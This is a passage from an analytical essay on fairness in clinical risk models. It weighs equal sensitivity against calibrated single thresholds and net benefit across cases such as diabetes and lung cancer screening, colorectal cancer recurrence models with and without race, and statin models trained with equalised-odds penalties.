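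But they would not be much worse off. The formula above gives a loss of at most about 0.5 cases per 1,000 White patients and 0.8 per 1,000 Asian patients. The loss is small because everyone whose testing decision changes has a risk near the threshold, where testing and not testing are almost equally good.

Equalising sensitivity in the same data takes thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, and leaves 0.7% of cases undetected in each group. The weights these thresholds imply are harder to defend than the small losses. A clinic that screens at 0.9% acts as if one missed case were as bad as 110 unnecessary tests, compared with 39 at a threshold of 2.5%. To equalise sensitivity, the clinic would therefore have to treat a missed case as almost three times as serious in a White patient as in an Asian patient.

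The gaps are much larger in lung cancer screening. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues applied an existing risk model to participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, using the recommended 2% threshold. Goel co-authored both this review and the diabetes paper, so their arguments are not independent.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
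|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above the 2% threshold | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 90% | 56% | 72% |
| Threshold that gives a sensitivity of about 85% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The rule misses 44% of lung cancers in Hispanic people. To find more of them with the same model, a clinic would have to scan Hispanic people whose risk is as low as 1.1%, and some of those scans would lead to painful biopsies or surgery in people who don't have cancer.

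*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) defines the degree of infra-marginality as the share of people who get a different decision from the one that a single threshold on true risks would give them. It would be about 9% for White patients and 8% for Asian patients under the plan to equalise diabetes screening, and 15% in group B. The measure counts every changed decision equally, so a plan that does very little harm can look drastic. It also requires knowing the true risks, which Biswas and colleagues say depends on objective outcomes and a representative sample. A national survey that tests every participant's blood comes closer to meeting those conditions than most hospital records do.

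Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a much-expanded revision of the 2018 paper, conclude more generally that rules satisfying the usual fairness definitions are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", which means that some other available rule would do better by every goal at stake. Group B is a simple example, because the lower threshold adds 150 patients who would, on average, be better off without the intervention, and nobody in group A benefits.

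### The claim of the patient who is ill

The case for equal opportunity concerns people who have the disease. Anderson and colleagues chose the measure for UTICalc on the grounds that children with a urinary infection should have the same chance of being identified whatever their race. A group's low average risk does not help a sick patient in that group who goes home undetected.

Some researchers instead argue for equal sensitivity on the grounds that missed cases do more harm than false alarms. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) adopts it, reasoning that false negatives should be the primary fairness concern because the benefit of a diagnosis far exceeds the potential harm. *What makes clinical machine learning fair*, an ethics framework, chooses the same measure for a hospital alarm because a missed event can be fatal. These are good reasons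 for a low threshold in every group. If missing a case is as bad as 50 false alarms, the clinic should act at a risk of about 2% for everyone, which will raise sensitivity in all groups without making it equal.

The argument from the sick patient's claim doesn't depend on costs, and it is strongest when the model uses race. Suppose an Asian patient and a White patient have the same age and BMI, and both have diabetes. The model can put the Asian patient's risk above the 1.5% threshold and the White patient's below it, so the clinic tests only the Asian patient. Since the two differ only in race, it is hard to deny that the clinic missed the White patient because of race.

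The best answer to this is that, before the test, nobody can tell which of the many White patients with a risk of, say, 1% are ill. If the threshold reflects the burden of screening on these patients, each of them has a reason to prefer not to be screened. Lowering the threshold for White patients would help the few who are ill but burden the many who are not, even though the change was meant to help White patients as a group.

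That answer is weaker where places are limited, because giving a place to one person then means denying it to another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should divide free rides to court between its Black and White residents. The Black residents lived further away, so their rides cost more. Only 19% chose the division that would get the most people to court. Giving half of the rides to Black residents would have produced 710 extra court appearances instead of 730, and many people would accept that reduction. A hospital with 100 places in a care programme is more like the city than like the diabetes clinic.

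Philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair. Much of the debate concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes that false positives are the errors that harm offenders in this setting, because a high score makes bail less likely. Philosophers have therefore argued mostly about false positive rates, but the same arguments apply to missed cases in screening.

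Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a role for error rates. She argues that equal predictive value concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness concerns how to treat people. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, someone may have weighed the two errors differently for each group, which is a reason to suspect unfairness but not proof of it. The ratio can differ even when the weights are the same, as they were at the clinic for groups C and D, where it is 14 to 1 and about 1.6 to 1 respectively.

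In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Robert Long (2021) argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. Brian Hedden also denies that unequal rates are unfair in themselves. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and are randomly assigned to two rooms. Someone who predicts heads for every coin that favours heads treats everyone alike, and no other method could do better. The error rates can still differ between the rooms, even if both produce the same share of heads. I find this convincing for coins, but a medical risk is different because it depends on what the clinic has measured.

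### When a gap exposes a poor predictor

In group D, 100 patients have a 30% risk and 900 have a 5% risk. Suppose only a blood test can tell them apart, and the clinic doesn't offer it to this group. The model then gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 7.5%. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, since 75 of them are ill. But it is below the 10% threshold, so the rule flags nobody, and sensitivity falls from 40% to zero.

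The clinic could still say that it applies one threshold to calibrated risks and treats equal risks equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who favour that policy, describe the same danger in lending. If a bank bases its scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, the scores may be calibrated for every group, yet the bank will refuse loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in poorer areas. They add that designers can leave out important predictors through inexperience as well as malice.

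Moving the threshold wouldn't help group D. Everyone in the group has the same score, so the clinic could only flag all of them, for a net benefit of −0.028, or choose among them at random. Offering the test would raise net benefit from zero to 0.022. The sensitivity gap correctly indicated a problem here, but equalising sensitivity with the existing model would have been the wrong response.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports that researchers commonly take differences in such measures between subgroups as evidence of unfairness. The direction of the gap is a rough guide to whether it is a warning sign or reflects a harmless difference in risk. In groups C and D, as in the diabetes and lung cancer data, sensitivity was higher in the higher-risk group. If a rule instead misses a larger share of the sick in the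 higher-risk group, the usual effect of infra-marginality can't easily explain the gap.

The official diabetes guideline fails this check. Northwestern University's *Use Age, not Weight, to Screen for Diabetes* (2023) reports that the guideline is more likely to miss Asian American adults than any other racial group, because they often develop diabetes at a normal weight. With the risk model, they were less likely to be missed than the other group that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared. The difference comes from the guideline's BMI cut-off. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that a 35-year-old Asian adult with a BMI of 20 has the same risk as a White adult who just qualifies for screening, although the plausible range for that BMI runs from below 18.5 to 23. The guideline therefore excludes Asian adults who are at higher risk than White adults it includes.

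Lung cancer screening shows the same reversal. The Task Force selects people by age and smoking history, and studies that Coots and colleagues cite found that these criteria miss a larger share of lung cancers in Black people than in White people. Coots and colleagues object that the studies ignore differences in risk distributions. But their own risk model finds a larger share of cancers in Black people than in White people, so those differences don't seem to explain the guideline's gap, though some doubt remains because the two comparisons involved different people. A more likely explanation is that smoking history alone understates Black people's risk.

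The sensitivity gap in UTICalc is also weak evidence on its own that the risk estimates were wrong. Version 1 gave Black children lower risk estimates, so it would have missed a larger share of their infections even if those estimates had been correct.

A Dutch example is less clear. Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, tested models that predict hospital readmission and dementia from primary care records. The area under the ROC curve was almost the same for women and men, but the error rates differed. Women were readmitted less often, and the readmission model flagged a smaller share of women than of men, both among patients who were readmitted and among those who were not, as expected from infra-marginality. Women also had less recorded dementia (2.1%, compared with 2.5% of men), yet the dementia model flagged a larger share of women than of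 men, both among patients with recorded dementia and among those without it. The model may overestimate women's risk, or women's risks may be spread differently around the threshold. A calibration plot for each sex would help to settle this. Markus concludes that measures of discrimination and calibration are not enough to assess fairness, but the study measured calibration with the Brier score, which also depends on discrimination and on how common the outcome is.

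Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that error rates are informative for some tasks. They cite speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers. Nobody would expect one group's speech to be inherently harder to transcribe, so the gap points to a fault in the system, probably too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data.

### Adjusting sensitivity for risk

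In *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*, Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to separate the two explanations. Their adjusted true positive rate is the sensitivity a rule would have in a group if that group had the same distribution of risk as a reference group. Epidemiologists adjust for age in the same way when they compare death rates in two towns.

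With group C as the reference, each of group D's 100 high-risk patients counts as five patients, to match C's 500, and each of its 900 low-risk patients counts as five-ninths of a patient. The adjusted group has 150 cases above the threshold and 25 below it, so its sensitivity is 86%, the same as C's. The whole 46-point gap came from the groups' different mixes of high-risk and low-risk patients. Hegarty and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a model that predicts death within six months, which hospitals can use to refer patients for palliative care.

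When both groups share a threshold, the adjusted measure can detect only miscalibration, where the same score corresponds to a 10% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another. If predicted risks are calibrated in both groups, patients with equal predicted risks always get the same decision, so the adjusted gap is zero. The measure is useful because it expresses miscalibration as a share of cases missed, which is easier to understand than a calibration plot.

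Reweighting can't detect a missing predictor unless someone estimates the underlying risk from better information than the model has. In group D without the blood test, every patient has a score of 7.5%, so there are no patients with scores of 30% or 5% to reweight. In less extreme cases the calculation would be possible, but it would treat the missing predictor's effect on the scores as a real difference in patients' risk and remove that part of the gap.

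*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) presents the decision to adjust for risk as a choice between social stances. Comparing only people with similar risk scores assumes a level playing field, whereas comparing whole groups emphasizes systemic inequality. In medicine, that choice depends partly on facts. An auditor can report the raw and adjusted gaps with each group's area under the ROC curve and net benefit, then check whether a test or a better record would separate the sick from the healthy in the group with the lower sensitivity.

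## Colorectal cancer recurrence: leaving race out of a model

The diabetes model in the previous section used race because its predictions were miscalibrated without it, but several medical societies have taken race out of their risk calculators. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tested the effect of removing race from a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. They concluded that including race made the model fairer on most measures. Net benefit was higher with race in two groups and without it in the other two, but all four differences are small enough to be due to chance.

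### Four models for one decision

The study followed 4,230 patients who had surgery for stage I to III colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system that also insures its patients. Median follow-up was 5.8 years. After surgery, doctors check for recurrence with regular visits and tests. They could use a risk model to direct intensive surveillance to the patients most likely to need it and spare the others the burden.

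Khor and colleagues set the threshold at a 5% risk of recurrence within three years, reasoning that a missed recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. At this threshold, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 patients given unnecessary surveillance. The rule flags roughly three-quarters of all patients.

They built four models:

- The race-neutral model leaves race out.
- The race-sensitive model includes race and lets its effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
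- The interaction model lets race change the effect of every predictor.
- The race-stratified model is a separate model for each group.

They fitted each model on four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the held-out fifth until every patient had a prediction. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the race-neutral model and the figure after it is for the race-sensitive one.

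| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 3.1% → 7.9% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 10.0% → 1.6% |
| False positive rate | 69.1% → 64.1% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 64.4% → 81.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.0% → 13.3% | 20.1% → 18.1% | 16.9% → 16.3% | 16.3% → 14.4% |
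| Negative predictive value | 98.8% → 97.6% | 95.6% → 95.4% | 93.6% → 93.9% | 96.0% → 98.7% |
| Calibration of race-neutral model | Best | Worst | Between | Between |
| Standardised net benefit | 62.7% → 60.4% | 72.5% → 70.9% | 65.2% → 66.2% | 65.7% → 67.5% |
| The same, treating all | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients whose cancer does not return. With the race-neutral model, cancer returned in 1.2% of unflagged White patients and 4.4% of unflagged Black patients, so a low score was much less reassuring for Black patients.

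Khor and colleagues assessed calibration with the slope of observed against predicted risk, which should be 1. The race-neutral model had a slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 among Black patients, so its predictions for Black patients were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. The race-sensitive model reduced the slope among Black patients to 1.09.

### Standardised net benefit

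Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by prevalence:

Standardised net benefit = sensitivity − (1 − π)/π × false positive rate × t/(1 − t)

Because a perfect rule has a net benefit of π, its standardised net benefit is always 100%. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, give the example of a model with a net benefit of 0.055 where prevalence is 10%. The standardised figure is 55%, so the model is worth as much as a policy that treats 55% of the sick and nobody else. (They abbreviate the measure to sNB, which later researchers also use for subgroup net benefit, a different quantity.)

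Dividing by prevalence makes groups easier to compare, but a rule still needs to be compared with the defaults. The race-neutral model scores higher for Black patients (72.5%) than for White patients (62.7%), but so would intensive surveillance for everyone (70.5% and 50.5%). Compared with that default, the model adds 2 points for Black patients and 12 for White patients.

For Hispanic patients, all four models have a lower net benefit than treating everyone. Hoessly's test leads to the same conclusion, because more than 6% of the Hispanic patients the rule does not select for treatment have a recurrence, which is above the 5% threshold.

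### The verdicts side by side

Khor and colleagues defined racial bias as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| | Gap, race-neutral | Gap, race-sensitive | Model with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.073 | 0.047 | Race-sensitive |
| False negative rate | 8.9 points | 7.6 points | Race-stratified (1.2) |
| False positive rate | 5.6 points | 17.8 points | Race-neutral |
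| Positive predictive value | 7.1 points | 4.9 points | Race-sensitive |
| Negative predictive value | 5.1 points | 4.8 points | Race-sensitive |

The race-sensitive model also had the most even calibration, and it did well on the listed measures overall. But the 95% intervals for the two models overlap heavily on every measure except the false positive rate, where the race-neutral model is clearly more even.

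Some of the narrowing came from worse results for the group that had been better served. The gap in the area under the curve shrank because the figure for Black patients, the highest of the four, fell from 0.79 to 0.76, while no group's figure rose. The race-stratified model almost closed the gap in false negative rates, but about two-thirds of that reduction came from missing more recurrences in White patients, whose false negative rate rose from 3.1% to 8.4%. For this reason, Khor and colleagues warn that a measure of bias needs to be read alongside overall performance.

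The equal opportunity difference supports including race more strongly. The race-neutral model's sensitivity was 5.2 points lower for Black patients than for White patients, 6.9 points lower for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 8.9 points lower for Hispanic patients. These gaps suggest that the model underestimated risk in the three groups. Infra-marginality can't easily explain them, because recurrence is more common in these groups than in White patients. With the race-sensitive model, sensitivity was 0.9 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, 6.3 points higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 1.3 points lower for Hispanic patients.

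Adding race reversed the accuracy gap. The published rates imply that the race-neutral rule was about 6 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, and the race-sensitive rule was about 6 points less accurate. With race included, the rule flagged more Black patients, most of whom would have no recurrence, and fewer White patients.

Whether removing race from a model helps a group get care depends first on whether race raised or lowered that group's predicted risk. Removing race narrowed the sensitivity gap in UTICalc, where it had lowered Black children's estimated risk, but in the colorectal model race generally raises the estimates for minority patients.

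### How better calibration can come with lower net benefit

At a 5% threshold, two models differ in net benefit only because of patients whom one flags and the other doesn't. The published rates give a rough count of these patients, assuming that every patient counted towards the three-year results. The figures are net, so patients flagged only by one model cancel out patients flagged only by the other.

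| Effect of adding race | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in patients flagged | −112 | +48 | +50 | +80 |
| Recurrences among those patients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Recurrences expected at 5% risk | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Change in net benefit, in recurrences found | −5 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Net benefit would not change if exactly 5% of the patients who crossed the risk threshold had a recurrence. The 48 extra Black patients had about one recurrence, fewer than the two or three needed to justify the added surveillance, so net benefit fell in that group. The 80 extra Asian and Pacific Islander patients had five recurrences, one more than needed, so net benefit rose.

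The conclusion for each of the three minority groups would have been reversed if two recurrences had fallen on the other side of the threshold. Khor and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for net benefit, but the counts suggest how wide they would be. A count of 10 has a margin of error of about 6, so the loss of 5 among White patients is compatible with no loss. The smaller changes in the other groups are also compatible with no change. For Asian and Pacific Islander patients, the gain is about 22 recurrences per 10,000 patients. A study would need about 8,000 patients from this group to reduce the margin of error to that size, and this one had 490.

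Chance is probably not the only reason. The calibration slope summarises the whole range of risk, and a model can improve among patients at 20% or 30% risk without improving among those near 5%. Kerr and colleagues point out that miscalibration can only reduce net benefit, but that result compares a model with a recalibrated version of itself, whereas the race-neutral and race-sensitive models also rank patients differently. Adding the same race effect to every Black patient's score would leave their order unchanged, so the fall in the area under the curve for Black patients probably comes from the separate effects for each stage. The model estimated these effects from only about 84 recurrences in Black patients.

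I would therefore not use these net benefit figures to choose between the two models for any group. The evidence that the race-neutral model underestimated risk in minority groups is stronger, because the calibration and sensitivity results both support this conclusion.

### From calibration to decisions to net benefit

In larger datasets, too, removing race can spoil calibration but barely change net benefit. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, separate three questions: how much race changes the predicted risks, how many decisions then change, and how much those changes are worth to patients. Coots and Goel worked on both this paper and the diabetes study.

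They treated the predictions of three published models that use race as the true risks. To remove race, they calculated each person's risk as if that person were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in turn, then averaged the four results, weighting each by that group's share of people with the same values for the other predictors.

The resulting predictions were badly miscalibrated. They underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer, but few decisions changed.

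| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Statin | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% over 10 years | 1.67% over 5 years | 2% over 5 years |
| Same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Gain from adding race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The largest gain in any racial group was 17 per 10,000. (The unit differs slightly from the usual one. Coots and colleagues charge the cost of treatment to everyone treated, so their figures are ordinary net benefit multiplied by 1 − t.)

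Suppose a model without race puts a Black patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk at 15% when it is really 20%. The error is serious, but the patient is offered a statin either way, because both figures are above the 7.5% treatment threshold. The error matters only if the estimated and true risks fall on opposite sides of 7.5%, for example at 7% and 8.5%. Even then the loss is small, as it was for the diabetes patients near their threshold. It is 8.5% minus 7.5%, or 0.01, where 1 is the value of treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease.

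The two effects multiply. If a model underestimates everyone's risk in a group by δ, the patients who wrongly miss treatment are those whose true risk lies between t and t + δ. When the group is spread evenly over that range, with a density of f, they make up fδ of the group and lose δ/2 each on average, so the total loss is

fδ²/2.

If 3% of the group falls in each percentage point of risk, a 2-point error in predicted risk changes 6% of decisions and lowers net benefit by 6 per 10,000 patients. Halving the error to 1 point halves the number of changed decisions but cuts the loss to a quarter, or 1.5 per 10,000.

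This reasoning fails when treatment is scarce, because capacity then sets the cut-off, which may be far from the point of indifference. Coots and colleagues imagine that statins are available only to people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, the top quarter. Everyone close to that cut-off would benefit from treatment, so a wrong decision does much more harm. Adding race to the model would then increase the benefit to Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 without it.

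Coots and colleagues assumed that the predictions with race were correct, so adding race could never reduce net benefit in their calculations. Khor and colleagues compared predictions with recorded recurrences and could therefore find losses. A newly trained model without race could recover some of the lost accuracy from other predictors. Although a gain of 2 per 10,000 is small for each person, it is equivalent to 2,000 cases across 10 million adults.

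### The argument over race as a predictor

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 medical societies had removed race from their equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that the accuracy lost by removing it would be unfair to underserved groups.

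One objection to using race is that it encourages essentialism, the belief that racial groups differ by nature. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, 2023) argue that algorithms which treat race as a proxy for biology have led to unjust and harmful care. They recommend that algorithms account for social causes such as structural racism. Manski (*What is the general Welfare?*, 2025) replies that race can be a social construct and still carry information about a patient's risk.

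Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give an example in which race matters because of data quality rather than biology. They studied 77,836 adults, mostly recruited at community health centres in the southern United States, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A recorded family history of the disease raised the odds by 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black participants, who were more likely not to know their family history. A model without race treated "no known family history" as equally reassuring for everyone and so underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race to the model raised the Black share of the half with higher predicted risk from 66% to 74%. Better family histories would be a better remedy, but a clinic can't get them by changing the model.

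These replies show that a model can use race without assuming anything about biology, but a doctor who sees the score rise when "Black" is selected may still think the model assumes a biological difference.

Leaving race out also involves assumptions. Lung function tests compare how much air a patient can blow out in one second with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The older equations gave lower expected values for Black patients, and the new ones use an average across racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using the new equations amounts to assuming that social and environmental harm caused 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and White Americans. An earlier study that Adibi led estimated about 26%. The average may still be the better choice for diagnosis, because *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports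 estimates that it improves the recognition of lung disease in Black people.

Another objection concerns trust. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist describes spending half an hour on a careful, patient-centred visit and then reaching the question "Black, White, or other?" in the heart risk calculator.

Surveys suggest that most patients mind the use of race in calculators less than doctors fear. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* reports on 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. Of these, 88% were comfortable with a calculator using race if a clinician explained why, and only 13% thought that medicine should never use it. They were less comfortable with postcodes, a common substitute for race. Answers were similar among people who had experienced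 racism in health care. But the respondents were volunteers on a paid survey site, with a median age of 32. It is also easier to approve of a hypothetical calculator than to answer a question about race in a clinic.

The best-supported objection to using race is that the categories are poor. In the same survey, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the calculator, disagreed that its categories represented them well. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) measured how adding race affected lung function equations built from British data. Adding race reduced the average error for Asian people in Britain by 23% to 48%, but increased it by 2% to 19% for Asian people in an American survey. One likely reason is that "Asian" covers different populations in the two countries. The British data had no Hispanic category, so the equations classed Hispanic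 Americans as "Other", and adding race increased their error by 4% to 36%. Khor and colleagues had similar difficulties, combining Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients into one group and leaving out multiracial patients because there were too few. A hospital that wants to use race in a model therefore needs to test the model on its own patients.

The figures from Coots and colleagues indicate roughly how serious these objections must be to outweigh the benefit of including race. A cardiovascular model without race is worth 388 per 10,000 people, and adding race is worth another 2. If the question about race led one typical patient in 200 to abandon the assessment and go without treatment, the loss would cancel the gain. For the breast cancer drugs, the figure is about one in 22. Where statins are scarce, the gain for Black patients is 15% of what the model achieves without race,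 so about one Black patient in eight would have to abandon the assessment to cancel it.

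## Statin treatment: training a model to equalise error rates

Instead of removing race from a model's inputs, developers can penalise the model during training for error rates that differ between groups. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested this approach on the records of 5.8 million insured Americans. The decision was whether to prescribe a statin, which lowers cholesterol. Strong penalties reduced net benefit in every group. Milder methods sometimes helped a little, but only by correcting miscalibration that changing the threshold could have corrected just as well.

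### Who is offered a statin

Statins prevent heart attacks and strokes, but they sometimes cause muscle problems or diabetes. American doctors therefore recommend them mainly to people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above a threshold. Until 2026 that threshold was 7.5%, though doctors could consider a statin from 5%, and a risk of 20% or more counted as high. Doctors estimated the risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013, which have separate versions for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. The equations were developed from mostly Black and White cohorts, according to *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*.

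In March 2026 the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 guideline. Doctors now use the PREVENT equations, which have one version for each sex, leave out race and add kidney function. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that their developers used data on 3.2 million adults from 1992 to 2022. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, give the new thresholds for people without known cardiovascular disease:

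| Ten-year risk | Advice |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Healthy living. A statin is reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL or 30-year risk is at least 10% |
| 3% to under 5% | Consider a statin after discussion |
| 5% to under 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

The thresholds are lower largely because PREVENT gives lower risk estimates than the older equations. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, which reproduces the guideline's rationale, reports that they are about 40% to 50% lower. Someone at 7.5% on the old equations would typically be at about 4% on the new ones. The rationale also cites trials in which the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at risks of about 3% or higher.

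Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, studied 36,430 patients in Tennessee who were not on statins. Switching to the new PREVENT equations while keeping the old 7.5% threshold cut the number eligible by 78%. They also cite an estimate that using PREVENT at the old threshold for statins and blood pressure drugs would lead to 107,000 more heart attacks nationally over ten years. A threshold of 7.5% has no fixed clinical meaning until someone has checked what risk a score of 7.5% stands for. The problem with training for equal error rates lies in this link between score and risk.

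### Five ways to train the model

Pfohl and colleagues used insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They trained models to predict a heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years, and used a quarter of the patients for testing. The inputs included race, ethnicity and sex.

Ordinary training minimises the average log-loss, a score that punishes a prediction more heavily the more confidently wrong it is. With enough data this favours calibrated risks, because a model achieves the lowest expected log-loss by predicting the true probability. Pfohl and colleagues compared a single ordinary model for everyone with four alternatives:

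- A separate ordinary model for each group.
- A penalty on differences between groups in log-loss or in the area under the ROC curve.
- Training for the worst-off group. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups in which the model is performing worst.
- A penalty on departures from equalised odds. The algorithm compares the scores of each group's future patients with those of all future patients, does the same for people who stay healthy, and adds to the loss when the distributions differ.

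The weight λ sets how much the last of these penalties counts in training. Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary model. The team tried five values from 0.01 to 10.

To judge the results, they measured net benefit in cardiovascular events prevented. They assumed that a statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, r = 27.5%, and that its harm is the same for everyone. Their formula simplifies to

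Net benefit = r × share treated × (positive predictive value − t).

Suppose a clinic treats 60% of its patients, and 15% of those treated would have an event without statins. Statins prevent about 248 events per 10,000 clinic patients. At a threshold of 7.5%, the harm of treatment counts as 124 events, so the net benefit is 124 per 10,000. This equals the ordinary net benefit multiplied by r(1 − t). That factor is the same for every model at a given threshold, so the change of unit does not affect which model has the highest net benefit.

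The formula also gives the number of people a doctor would be willing to treat for ten years to prevent one event. That number is about 48 at a threshold of 7.5%, and about 73 at today's 5%, assuming the same drug effect.

The groups had different baseline risks. In the table, the net benefit of treating everyone comes from the formula above, and the last column shows an effect of equalised odds that is explained below.

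| | Patients | Event within ten years | Net benefit of treating all at t = 7.5%, per 10,000 | Risk at the score where an Asian patient's risk is 7.5%, under equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 165,198 | 8.3% | 22 | 7.5% |
| Hispanic | 433,238 | 10.4% | 80 | 9.4% |
| White | 3,886,169 | 11.0% | 96 | 10.0% |
| Black | 438,144 | 13.6% | 168 | 12.4% |

Another 880,116 patients were in a category called "Other". Among women 10.5% had an event, and among men 12.0%.

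### What each method did to net benefit

Pfohl and colleagues evaluated each model at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, with separate results by race and ethnicity, by sex, and for people with conditions such as diabetes. The comparisons below are with the single ordinary model.

| Training method | Ranking of patients (area under the curve) | Net benefit at the fixed thresholds | Net benefit after correcting the threshold |
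|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Similar in some groups, mostly the large ones | Slightly higher in some groups | No group gained |
| Penalty on gaps in log-loss or ranking | Usually much worse | No consistent gain | No group gained |
| Worst-off group | Usually worse, least so when training targeted ranking | Slightly higher in some groups when training targeted ranking | No group gained |
| Weak equalised odds penalty | Slightly worse | Little change at 7.5%, possibly higher at 20% | No group gained |
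| Strong equalised odds penalty | Modestly worse in every group | Clearly lower in every group | Still lower, but by less |

The team published the net benefits for each group as charts, without exact figures. Judging by the charts' scales, the first three methods reduced the number of prevented events by at most about 3 per 1,000 patients at the 7.5% threshold and 10 per 1,000 at 20%. These losses are small for one patient, but a loss of 3 per 1,000 would be larger than the whole benefit of treating every Asian patient at the 7.5% threshold.

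Training for the worst-off group was the most obviously appealing approach because it aims to raise the lowest performance rather than equalise anything. It failed mainly because giving a group more weight adds no information about that group. The ordinary model could already use race and sex, and it learned from all 3.6 million training records.

The outcome was partly predictable, because moving cut-offs away from a well-chosen threshold lowers net benefit when risks are calibrated, as in the diabetes screening data. But real models are imperfect, so a fairness penalty might still help by accident, and sometimes it did. The ordinary model somewhat overestimated risk in every group, and a weak equalised odds penalty improved its calibration. This is a reason to check an ordinary model's calibration, which takes much less effort than retraining it.

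### Why equal error rates spoil the threshold

The ordinary model's sensitivity was highest in Black patients and lowest in Asian patients. Its false positive rate was also highest in Black patients. Both rates followed the order of the groups' actual risks, as expected from infra-marginality. A penalty that removes these differences must make the same score correspond to different risks in different groups.

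Bayes' theorem shows by how much. Suppose the training fully succeeds, so that people who will have an event have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do people who won't. Then

odds of an event at a given score = π/(1 − π) × L,

where L is how many times more common that score is among people who have an event than among people who don't. L is now the same in all groups, but π/(1 − π) is 0.157 for Black patients and 0.090 for Asian patients. At every score, a Black patient therefore has 1.74 times the odds of an event that an Asian patient has. At the score where an Asian patient's risk is 7.5%, a Black patient's is 12.4%. If the clinic applies one cut-off there, it withholds statins from Black patients with a 10% or 12% risk while giving them to Asian patients with an 8% risk. The group with the most heart disease would have to meet the strictest standard, in the name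 of fairness.

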